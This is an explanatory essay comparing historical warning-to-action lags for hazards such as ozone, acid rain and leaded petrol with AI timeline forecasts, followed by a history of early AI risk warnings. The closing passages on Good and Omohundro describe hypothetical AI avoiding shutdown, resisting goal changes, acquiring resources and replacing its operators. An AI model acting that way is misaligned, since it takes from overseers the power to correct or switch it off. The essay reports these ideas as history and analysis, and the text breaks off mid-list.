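# How Much Lead Time Is Left on AI Risk Under Short and Long Timeline Forecasts

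## What does it mean to ask how much lead time is left?

Lead time on artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the time societies have to respond between the first credible warning of a danger and the arrival of the technology that brings it. The dangers here are extreme, such as AI systems that escape human control or help people kill on a large scale. In well-known cases, governments brought earlier technologies under control thirteen to thirty years after the first credible warning. Forecasts of AI powerful enough to pose such dangers run from 2027 to about 2050. Whether a response as slow as the earlier ones would come in time depends on which forecast is right and on the date chosen for the first credible warning.

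### The terms and a small example

Counting from a warning has a precedent in environmental history. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the early warnings about fourteen hazards and traces how people used the information or failed to use it. The preface puts the first clear and credible warning about asbestos in 1898. It gives 1974 for chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, but acknowledges that some would point to earlier clues. The starting year is therefore partly a judgement, even for a well-studied hazard.

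The table sets out the terms, with figures from an invented case in which today is year 10.

| Term | Meaning | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Warning date | The year in which someone first set out a risk credibly in public | Year 0 |
| Effective action | Binding measures that reduce the hazard itself; statements and studies do not count | Year 15, if the response takes as long as past ones |
| Response lag | The years from the warning date to effective action | 15 years |
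| Arrival date | The year that a forecast gives for its AI milestone | Year 20 |
| Window | Arrival date minus warning date: all the time there is to respond | 20 years |
| Time used | Today minus the warning date | 10 years |
| Time remaining | Arrival date minus today | 10 years |

A response like past ones succeeds if the window is at least as long as the response lag. In the invented case, the window is twenty years and the lag is fifteen, so effective action comes five years before the technology.

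The time remaining should be compared with the part of the response still to be done. If a response takes fifteen years and ten years of that work are already done, it needs only five more, so it can finish in time if ten years remain. Comparing the full fifteen years with the ten remaining would wrongly suggest that the response will come five years late, because it ignores the time already used. The window is the sum of time used and time remaining, so asking whether the window covers the lag is the same as asking whether the time remaining covers the rest of the lag.

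That reasoning depends on the word "may", because years can pass after a warning without anyone doing much about it. If the first ten years in the example had produced nothing useful, and a response begun today needed the full fifteen, effective action would come in year 25, five years too late. But past response lags include idle years too. According to the European Environment Agency, people often ignored even "loud and late" warnings for a long time, and a lack of political will seems to have mattered more than a lack of trusted information. A decade with few results therefore does not prove that a response is behind the historical pace. To judge that, one has to compare what the decade produced with what earlier responses had produced by the same stage.

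Climate scientists have put a similar comparison into a formula. Timothy Lenton (2019), in *Tipping points too risky to bet against*, a comment written with several co-authors, defined an emergency as risk multiplied by urgency:

E = R × U = p × D × τ / T

Here p is the probability of a bad outcome, D the damage, τ the reaction time after an alert and T the time left in which intervention could avoid the outcome. In a passage that the website Resilience quotes, the authors conclude that if τ is larger than T, "we have lost control." On the day of the alert, this test is the same as the one above because no time has passed. Ten years later, it gives the right answer only if τ counts just the reaction time that remains.

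The ratio also explains why a distant danger can require early work. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (October 2019) that the right time to worry depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, people wouldn't wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because they couldn't know in advance how long it would take.

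The test simplifies in two ways. It treats the arrival date as the deadline, although serious harm could come sooner and useful decisions might still be possible afterwards. A response can also pass the test even if considerable harm remains. Effective action on chlorofluorocarbons, for example, did not undo the damage that earlier emissions had started, and in 2001 the European Environment Agency still expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following fifty years.

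### The argument from past successes

The hopeful view of AI risk starts from the historical record. In *Can we survive technology?*, John von Neumann (1955) asked whether people could make the necessary adjustments fast enough, at a time when the main worries were nuclear weapons and deliberate control of the climate. His most hopeful answer, reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, was that humans had been through similar tests and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through them, "after varying amounts of trouble". He thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance.

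Steve Newman's 2023 essay on the blog Second Thoughts, *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, shows why the remark about recipes matters so much to the argument. Solar panels in 1975 cost about 400 times as much as they did when he wrote. Wind turbines and batteries were primitive, oil and car companies opposed serious measures, and it was hard to picture halting emissions without giving up prosperity. People kept working at the problem anyway, and by 2023 solar power was cheaper than coal. If a problem can look this hopeless at the start and still yield to decades of effort, the lack of a finished plan for AI is rather weak evidence about whether societies will eventually cope.

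In Time's *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil offered biotechnology as a model for managing AI risk. He pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference on the dangers of recombinant DNA, whose guidelines became the basis of a strategy for keeping the field safe. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusts to the "culture of safety in advanced societies". Russell, who quotes that phrase, objects that such a culture consists of people who point out how things could fail and then find ways to prevent it. This seems right, so past successes are a reason to expect that warnings will have an effect, but not a reason to dismiss them.

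Within that limit the argument is strong, and people who are very worried about AI accept much of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, write in *Aren’t people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, on the book's website, that humanity rose to the threat of nuclear war and that an international treaty stopped the destruction of the ozone layer. The optimist can accept that AI is dangerous and still argue that it is one more of the hard technological risks that societies have managed when they had time, working institutions and repeated warnings.

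### The reply

The usual reply accepts the record but questions whether there is enough time. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues agree that government oversight has reduced risks in medicines, finance and nuclear energy. But they note that climate change took decades to acknowledge and confront, and that "for AI, decades could be too long". They argue that AI might outperform people across many critical fields within this decade or the next, and that losing control of it might be irreversible.

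In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio wrote that nobody knows when AI will match human experts at basically every cognitive task, whereas laws, regulators and treaties take "many years, if not decades" to put in place. This is a sound argument for starting early, but it is incomplete as an estimate of whether there is enough time, because he does not say how much of those years or decades has already passed.

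*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, also lists speed among the standard criticisms of borrowing institutions from the nuclear field, since AI develops faster than institutions respond. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, worked under favourable conditions, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025): scientists agreed about the risk, substitutes for the chemicals were identifiable, and the treaty included money and technology for developing countries. AI moves faster than environmental problems, involves a wider range of actors and has more immediate consequences for competition. If those differences matter, the lag for AI could be longer than it was for ozone, and the window shorter.

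In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) says he thinks people have done remarkably well at supplying safety as technology advanced, and that he would probably leave the matter to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than intelligent people at nearly all intellectual tasks, changes his mind partly because it could speed up science as a whole. Dangerous new technologies would then arrive faster, and a society would have to deal with several while still responding to the first. He guessed, with low confidence, that superintelligence is one to three decades off.

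The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. Newman concedes in his essay for Second Thoughts that AI will probably move faster than climate change, so either safety work must speed up or regulation must slow AI down. He could still advise patience because he expected the really serious risks to come in the medium and long term. But his climate example weakens that advice. He dates the recognition of climate change as a potentially serious problem to the 1950s, and in 2023 he was still waiting for fossil fuel demand to begin a permanent decline. A response to AI that took as long would come too late for every arrival date between 2027 and 2050, unless the warning was very old. The ozone treaty, which came thirteen years after the 1974 warning, is a much better precedent for optimists.

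Most of the disagreement is about when the warning came, how long a response takes, and when the technology will arrive. The arrival date is the hardest to determine, partly because it is unclear which technology is meant.

### What transformative AI is

Forecasters need a milestone to put a date on, and transformative AI is one of the broadest. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. Since this leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed version that any one of three developments would satisfy:

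- AI systems able to do, without human help, everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI systems able to do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- A technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

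The term "transformative AI" is deliberately looser than related terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can. A system that could only design and interpret experiments would be transformative without being AGI if it sped up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of the two are therefore not interchangeable, and transformative AI should normally come first.

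Even so, the concept remains unclear. Luke Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. One ambiguity directly affects lead time: Karnofsky's rough definition requires the transition to happen, while the first two items on his list require only that AI be capable of certain work.

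Years could pass between the invention of powerful AI and its widespread use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine software that predicts criminal behaviour, insurance claims or the mistreatment of children. Most of these tools still use simple regression on a few hand-picked factors, and in this area the spread of AI "lags decades behind innovation", largely for safety reasons. If all powerful AI spread like that, societies would have far longer to respond than the date of invention suggests. But this evidence comes from cautious institutions making decisions about individuals, and an AI company using a new model for its own research does not face the same delay.

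### What a forecast is

A forecast of a milestone like this spreads probability over many years, and the single date people quote is usually the median. A median of 2035 means the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to come by then as to come later or never. That leaves nine years, counted in whole calendar years from 4 December 2026, but the forecaster also sees a substantial chance of having less time.

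A 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which Karnofsky discusses, gives a real example of a spread. Each researcher who replied named the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of AI able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 50% year is that respondent's own median, which is different from a median taken across respondents. The survey's results also depend on how the answers are combined. For the 10% year, the median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, a gap twice the five-year margin in the invented case. Karnofsky also suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought.

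He gave no median of his own. He saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years (by 2036), which was enough for him to treat the risks as a priority.

The same caution applies to the test. Suppose two forecasters both give year 20 as their median, so both imply a window of twenty years. One puts the 10% year at 16 and the 90% year at 30, and the other puts them at 11 and 60. A response that takes fifteen years has a better than 90% chance of coming in time on the first forecast. On the second, that chance is below 90% and could be close to half. If the median were year 15, the window would equal the lag and the response would pass the test, but its chance of coming in time would be about even.

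## How long did past successes take from warning to action?

The range of thirteen to thirty years comes from three cases: the ozone layer, acid rain and leaded petrol. In each case scientists published a warning that proved right, and governments eventually passed binding rules that greatly reduced the hazard. The length of each response lag depends on which years are chosen as the start and end, and in every case several choices are reasonable.

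### The ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foams because the chemicals were stable and seemed harmless. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that CFCs could destroy the stratospheric ozone layer, which protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Because CFCs are so stable, they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Molina and Rowland predicted this from chemistry, before anyone had observed the loss.

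Some people acted on the warning quickly. Consumers boycotted products containing CFCs, and Canada, the United States and a few Nordic countries phased out CFCs as propellants in spray cans. The European Environment Agency dates the US ban to 1977, only three years after the warning and several years before most of Europe did anything similar. But the bans did not cover refrigerators or foams, and most countries had no ban. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, a study of the case, therefore overstates the response with the phrase "an Immediate Global Response" in its subtitle.

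The international steps took longer. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, promising to cooperate on research and protect the ozone layer but accepting no limits on any chemical. Two months later Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. The thirteen-year count ends in September 1987, when governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which bound its parties to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century.

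Much of the delay was spent gathering evidence and getting governments to agree. For about a decade the case against CFCs rested largely on calculation, and a treaty was far from certain. Interested parties also met early warnings with confident claims of safety backed by little data, a pattern Needleman and Gee trace through CFCs, asbestos and leaded petrol in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. When governments agreed to cut CFCs in September 1987, scientists had still not established that the chemicals caused the ozone hole. The Montreal Protocol refers to the cuts as "precautionary measures".

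Halving the use of CFCs would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine, so the treaty had to become stricter. In March 1989, ministers meeting in Brussels accepted the need to end production of the listed CFCs. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, welcomed the decision but attributed it to "good fortune rather than good judgement". Later amendments required industrialised countries to stop producing CFCs, apart from a few essential uses, by 1996, 22 years after the warning.

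### Acid rain

Coal and oil contain sulphur, so burning them releases sulphur dioxide, which forms sulphuric acid in the air. The acid falls with rain and snow, strips calcium and other nutrients from soils, and can make lakes toxic to fish and the animals they eat.

On 24 October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén described acid rain in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. According to the IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute, the article put the problem on the political agenda. His full report followed in 1968, the year from which the usual count of 22 years starts. Odén had combined years of measurements of European rain with observations of Swedish rivers and lakes, and he concluded that rising sulphur dioxide emissions, many of them from other countries, were making the water acidic.

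An earlier clean-up had made this worse. More than 2,000 people died in the London smog of 1952, and British authorities responded by restricting coal smoke and relying on tall chimneys to dilute sulphur dioxide near the ground. According to Semb's *Sulphur dioxide*, air at street level gradually improved while total emissions kept growing, because new power stations released their sulphur from chimneys more than 100 metres high. The wind carried much of that sulphur abroad.

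Researchers spent most of the next decade proving where the acid came from. Eleven countries launched a joint study in 1972 through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The study's 1977 report linked the acid falling on Scandinavia to emissions in particular European states. The argument then turned to money. That year an editorial in *Nature* called acid rain a million-dollar problem with a billion-dollar solution, comparing the value of the lost fish with the cost of cleaning power-station gases. Erik Lykke of Norway's environment ministry replied that this left out the damage polluting countries did to themselves. A 1981 OECD study partly supported him, finding that the fish were worth little but that the damage to buildings and materials was comparable to the cost of cutting emissions.

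Governments also had to negotiate across the Cold War divide. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland increased their emissions tenfold between 1960 and 1985, and by then emitted more than the rest of north-west Europe combined. A 1979 convention included both blocs, but it mainly committed them to study the problem, share information and reduce emissions as far as possible. A smaller group of countries agreed to binding cuts. Ten countries meeting in Ottawa in March 1984 promised to cut sulphur dioxide by at least 30% by 1993, and according to AirClim's *Looking back over 40 years*, 21 countries signed a protocol to that effect in 1985. Britain, Poland and the United States did not sign.

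In Britain the main obstacle to cutting sulphur emissions was the Central Electricity Generating Board, the country's largest polluter. It repeatedly denied any link between sulphur and acidification and claimed that cuts would be ruinously expensive, according to Works in Progress' *The end of acid rain* (2023). The board later lowered its cost estimates under scrutiny, and Britain joined a stricter protocol in 1994.

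The United States was also slow to act. In 1980 Congress set up a ten-year research programme on acid rain, which Works in Progress calls well-meant but blames for "a decade-long vacuum in political action". President Reagan also commissioned a panel of experts, which concluded in 1983 that acid rain was a real problem and that the country should look for solutions. The panel submitted its report in April, the House of Representatives voted against a bill to cut sulphur in May, and the government did not publish the report until June. The coal lobby was strong, and officials argued that the press had exaggerated the damage.

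Pressure from Canada helped break the deadlock. Prime Minister Brian Mulroney told Congress in 1988 that acid rain had killed almost 15,000 Canadian lakes, and he argued that it was damaging both countries. The research programme confirmed in 1990 that many American lakes were acidic too. Congress passed the new US law, the Clean Air Act Amendments, in 1990. Works in Progress dates the law to within six months of George H. W. Bush's inauguration in January 1989, but that better fits when Bush proposed it. The law first limited emissions from the largest power plants and extended the limits to most others in 2000. US sulphur dioxide emissions fell by more than 90% between 1990 and 2019.

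### Leaded petrol

Oil companies added lead to petrol from the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, and for decades the industry's leading toxicologist, Robert Kehoe, argued that lead in the body was natural and therefore safe. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson refuted this by showing that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. The additive's makers tried to buy his cooperation with research funds, and after he refused, he lost long-standing contracts. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust fumes but are ruined by lead. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a phased reduction of lead in petrol in 1973. Producers sued, and a court set the rules aside, but an appeal restored them in 1976. Over the next four years, the amount of lead in American petrol halved and the lead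 in the average American's blood fell by 37%. Needleman and Gee date the end of leaded petrol in the United States to 1995. Other accounts give 1996, because the ban on selling it for road vehicles took effect on 1 January of that year.

The usual range rests on the dates in this table.

| Case | Warning | First partial step | Effective action | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | 1974, Molina and Rowland | 1977, US ban on CFCs in spray cans | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 years |
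| Acid rain | 1968, Odén's report | 1985, protocol on 30% cuts, without the US | 1990, US law | 22 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1965, Patterson | 1973, first EPA limits | 1995, end of leaded petrol in the US | 30 years |

Lack of knowledge explains only part of these lags. The study that settled whose sulphur was falling on Scandinavia appeared nine years after Odén's report, and the US law came thirteen years after the study. Equipment for removing sulphur also existed by 1977, when its price was criticised in the *Nature* editorial.

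Leaded petrol offers a closer comparison, because Germany and Britain both decided in 1971 to lower its lead content. Germany reached a limit of 0.15 grams per litre in 1976, whereas Britain chose that limit only in 1981. In a panel within Needleman and Gee's chapter, Nigel Haigh suggests that Britain may have been slower because it had the largest European factory making the additive.

The industry also had a substitute. Engineers knew in the 1920s that blending alcohol into petrol prevented knocking too, although it cost more. Needleman recalls asking a DuPont employee at dinner, after a good deal of wine, why the company hadn't developed a safer additive. The man answered that its economists expected petrol sales to level off, so the company would not spend $100 million on the research. This is one person's memory, but the public record also fits a company defending an old product for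 as long as it could.

### Other places to start and stop the clock

The three lags do not all end at the same kind of event. The ozone lag ends with the first binding international cuts, nine years before industrialised countries had to stop making CFCs. The leaded petrol lag ends when the fuel had left the market completely, more than twenty years after the first limits. By the strict definition of effective action, the leaded petrol lag would have ended by the late 1970s.

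To compare the three cases more fairly, the next table covers only the United States and uses the same two endpoints for each. It keeps the usual warning dates. The endpoints are the first binding limit aimed at the hazard and the year the rules covered nearly all of it.

| Case | Warning | First binding US limit | Lag | Nearly complete US control | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | 1974 | 1977 | 3 years | 1996 | 22 years |
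| Acid rain | 1968 | 1990 | 22 years | 2000 | 32 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1965 | 1973 | 8 years | 1995 | 30 years |

By this count, responses took 3 to 22 years to begin and 22 to 32 years to finish. The familiar range of 13 to 30 years falls in between because it mixes starting and finishing times. Which measure matters depends on the hazard. Lead harms people roughly in proportion to the dose, so halving the dose in four years protected many children. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, a half-finished response might leave most of the danger in place, so the time to finish would be the better guide.

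In Europe too, the length of the delay depends on which action counts as the end point. Odén's warning led to binding cuts of 30% in 1985, 17 years later, but the stricter protocol that Britain joined came 26 years after the warning.

Moving the start date can change the lag far more. The ozone case has the most secure start date. IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) notes that Paul Crutzen and others had warned in the early 1970s that nitrogen from human activities could destroy stratospheric ozone. Counting from those warnings would lengthen the lag to as much as 17 years. But they concerned a different pollutant and gave no basis for regulating CFCs, whose effect on ozone the European Environment Agency treats as unknown before 1974.

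Two earlier dates could count as the first warning about acid rain. In 1963, researchers at the Hubbard Brook forest in the United States began measuring rain and found it almost a hundred times more acidic than they expected. Counting from that year gives a lag of 27 years to the US law, but the measurement was not yet a public warning. The stronger candidate is 1872, when the British chemist Robert Angus Smith introduced the term "acid rain" after studying Manchester's air. He concluded that heavily acidic rain left no hope for vegetation. Counting from his warning gives a lag of 118 years. But Smith described damage around industrial cities, while Odén discovered that sulphur from one country could ruin the lakes of another.

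For leaded petrol, the earlier date is hard to dismiss because qualified people publicly warned of the right danger. In May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference on the additive after it had killed at least ten workers in the factories that made it. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told the meeting that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". The dean of Harvard Medical School, David Edsall, also saw a clear hazard to the public. The abstract of *Lead in petrol* (1990) likewise records that adding lead became standard international practice despite expert warnings.

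The United States took seventy years, counting from 1925, to end the use of leaded petrol. A committee spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers and found no good grounds for a ban. It urged the government to pay for longer studies, but the Public Health Service never did them. For the next forty years, the companies that profited from the additive carried out and paid for all the research on it, so very little independent evidence existed until Patterson, a geochemist, took up the question.

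So the thirty-year figure counts from the warning that finally led to action and omits the earlier one that failed. If we count the years for AI from the first credible warning, we should compare them with the seventy years for leaded petrol. The thirty-year figure is the right comparison only if we count from when the evidence about AI became hard to ignore.

### Asbestos and climate change

The three cases also all ended in success, so they are a poor guide to how slow a response can be. Asbestos is a counterexample. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked like jagged glass under the microscope. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that officials ignored such reports from the women inspectors, though nobody refuted them. By 1918 American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos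 workers.

Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust in 1931, after a government study found lung disease in 66% of those who had worked with the material for twenty years or more. This was 33 years after Deane's report, a lag close to the top of the usual range. But 1931 is a poor date for effective action. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out people who used the products, such as insulation workers. The authorities brought just two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968, and imports into the countries of the European Union did not peak until the mid-1970s. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998, a century after Deane's report.

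Counting from a later warning shortens this lag but does not bring it into the range. In 1960, doctors in South Africa published research linking asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that is normally fatal within a year. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused the disease, and Britain banned asbestos 34 years after that.

Part of the delay came from the disease itself, which can take ten to forty years to appear after someone breathes the dust. Whenever a new study revealed the harm from old working conditions, companies could reply that factories were now much cleaner, and it took decades more to find out whether the cleaner factories were safe. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna".

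Asbestos also stayed in use for economic reasons. It was cheap because workers, their families and the health service bore most of the cost of the illness it caused. American oil refineries were already using mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and substitutes existed for most purposes by the 1970s, but industry cartels worked to slow their spread.

The response to climate change has been slower still. Grassl and Metz, in *Climate change*, date the first scientifically credible warning about carbon dioxide from fossil fuels to 1897, which is 129 years ago. Counting from the 1950s, as Newman does, gives about seventy years. Industrialised countries accepted binding targets at Kyoto in 1997, a hundred years after the 1897 warning, but worldwide emissions kept rising, so the response has yet to reduce the hazard as a whole.

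Works in Progress suggests that sulphur pollution was much easier to tackle than climate change because cutting it protected a country's own people, forests and farmland as well as its neighbours'. Power stations could also fit cleaning equipment without giving up coal. The damage from climate change falls unevenly, so when a country pays for cuts, much of the benefit may go to others.

### How the cases were chosen

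Choosing cases because the response worked excludes failures from the range. Adding asbestos (100 years) and climate change (129 years so far) to the three successes (13, 22 and 30 years) gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The median lag rises from 22 years to 30. An average can't be calculated until the climate lag ends. A 30-year window would have been long enough in three of the five cases. These cases are still hand-picked, and a different five could give quite a different answer.

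The *Late lessons* studies are a better source because the European Environment Agency put the same questions to every author, which makes the histories comparable. The 2001 volume covered fourteen hazards, and a second volume later added others, including leaded petrol and climate change. The studies are not a statistical sample of lags, however. The editors chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists already understood, and in all fourteen of the original cases governments and others had at first taken something harmful to be harmless, so the selection favours late responses.

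Many contributors had taken part in the events they described. Farman, who discovered the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on CFCs, and Greenberg had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. The agency acknowledged this and argued that it needed people who had already studied the cases in depth. But this means that some of the people who dated the warnings had spent years trying to get others to listen.

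The editors also looked for the opposite mistake, action against a danger that turned out not to exist. They invited industry representatives to submit examples and were pointed to an American publication that listed about 25. When the editors asked for the best half dozen, the people who had recommended the list would not offer any, because on closer examination the examples were not robust enough. The volume therefore includes no false alarms. That gap matters for AI because part of the dispute is whether the warnings are right, and a slow response to a mistaken warning would do no harm.

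Quick successes are also easy to miss, since a disaster that never happened leaves little to study. The agency mentions in passing one possible example, a US ban in the early 1970s that may have helped the country avoid BSE, or mad cow disease. The ban prohibited the use of meat from sheep and goats infected with scrapie, a fatal brain disease, in the animal and human food chain.

To estimate the typical lag reliably, researchers would need to select warnings without regard to their outcomes. They would list every warning that qualified experts found credible in, say, 1970, and follow each one forward. Warnings still awaiting a response would count as lags of "at least" so many years, as climate change does above, and mistaken warnings would go into a separate group. Until someone compares such figures with the three successes, thirteen to thirty years is best read as the time that successful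 responses took. The thirty-year figure depends on counting from 1965 rather than 1925.

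## When was the first credible warning about AI risk?

Candidates for the first credible warning about AI run from 1951 to the summer of 2026, so the choice of date can add or remove 75 years. The ozone case offers a way to choose, because its starting year, 1974, is the most secure of the three. Molina and Rowland's warning had these qualities:

- It described a specific mechanism. Chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone in the stratosphere.
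- It rested on evidence that others could check. Other chemists could measure CFCs in the air and study the reactions in a laboratory.
- People able to act took it seriously. Within a few years, the United States had banned CFCs in spray cans.

The last of these tests needs care because its result depends on the audience as much as on the warning. Lucy Deane was right about asbestos in 1898, but officials ignored her. Applying the test strictly would date the first credible warning too late and make slow responses look quick. The test is still useful here because the usual range of thirteen to thirty years is also measured from warnings that led to action, and leaves out earlier ones that failed.

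### From Turing to Good

The fear that machines will replace people is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline that Luke Muehlhauser posted under his forum name, begins with the English writer Samuel Butler, who predicted in an 1863 article that machines would come to rule the world and wanted people to destroy all of them. His article is a poor candidate for the first credible warning because the machines he knew supplied power but could not process information.

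In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so he thought people should expect them to take control at some stage. He did not explain why or how they would do so, and he offered no evidence. Little evidence was available in 1951, since the first electronic computers were only a few years old.

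Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a much fuller argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science* (Wiener, 1960). He first argued that people may be too slow to control their machines. People control a machine by watching what it does and correcting it. If it acts faster than they can follow, it may finish before they understand what went wrong, just as a car can hit a wall before the driver can brake. This can happen even if they know how to stop the machine, because they may not realize in time that they need to.

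Wiener also worried that machines carry out their instructions literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody wants. A machine that learned strategy from war games might choose a policy that wins on points but destroys the country it is supposed to defend. He concluded that if people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they must give it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

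Wiener also had some evidence from checkers programs developed at IBM, which improved by reviewing past games and changing how much weight they gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener took this to mean that they had escaped their maker's fully effective control, which is a stretch, because the programmer could still switch the computer off. But other people could verify the result, and it counted against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

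Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, defended that belief in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces, and it has no will of its own. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel was surely right about his own program, but Wiener's argument requires only that a machine pursue its purpose and that the programmer fail to foresee where this leads, which can happen even if the machine has no will. Samuel's account allows for this, because a programmer who specifies the rules may not foresee the subsidiary intentions that follow from them.

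Wiener's warnings got publicity but no action. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reprints a newspaper clipping headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview, Wiener said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, and he blamed intellectual laziness. Samuel remained unconvinced. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, his comments on an earlier Wiener paper, he called that paper level-headed, in contrast with some later ones such as the 1960 article. In separate comments, he wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

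The next candidate is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which argues for building such a machine as much as it warns against it. Irving John Good, a British statistician, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent" machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

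Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. He explained how machines could overtake people but said little about why they would harm them. He also forecast, as quoted on the website organism.earth, that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, which gave later readers a reason to discount the mechanism he described but does not refute it.

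According to lukeprog, Good called in 1970 for an association to study the subject and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. Good also explained why switching off the power might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid and eventually replace them with robots, so people would have to watch its motivation. This comes close to the modern worry, but Good did not show why a machine with a harmless goal would try to avoid being switched off.

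### From Joy to the 2015 open letter

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote for a general audience in the magazine *Wired*. His essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), argued that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines are more dangerous than older weapons because they can copy themselves, while a bomb explodes only once. He added that knowledge alone might let a small group misuse these technologies, whereas building nuclear weapons took rare materials and large facilities.

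Joy's evidence about robots was the trend in computing power. He had expected progress in computer chips to reach physical limits around 2010, until physicists persuaded him that circuits made of single molecules were becoming practical. He now expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought was enough for an intelligent robot. Readers could check the trend, but it showed only that computing would be cheap. Joy relied largely on others for his account of what robots would do to people. One was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superior machines to outbid humans for energy and space. The most vivid accident in the essay, in which self-copying microscopic machines consume the living world, does not involve AI.

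Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Some people he spoke to replied that experts had already written about the dangers, as if knowing about them were a sufficient response. He also thought scientists had started their conferences on nuclear arms control about 15 years too late and that the same delay was happening again.

Two works from 2008 dealt with AI more directly. The researcher Stephen Omohundro set out to show that a harmless goal does not make an AI system harmless. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a conference paper, described tendencies that would appear in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless its builders explicitly counteracted them. A standard illustration is a system that always does whatever it predicts will lead to the most paperclips:

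1. If someone destroyed the system, there would be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to protect itself.
2. If someone gave it a different goal, there would also be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent the change.
3. With more resources it could make more paperclips, so it has a reason to acquire them.

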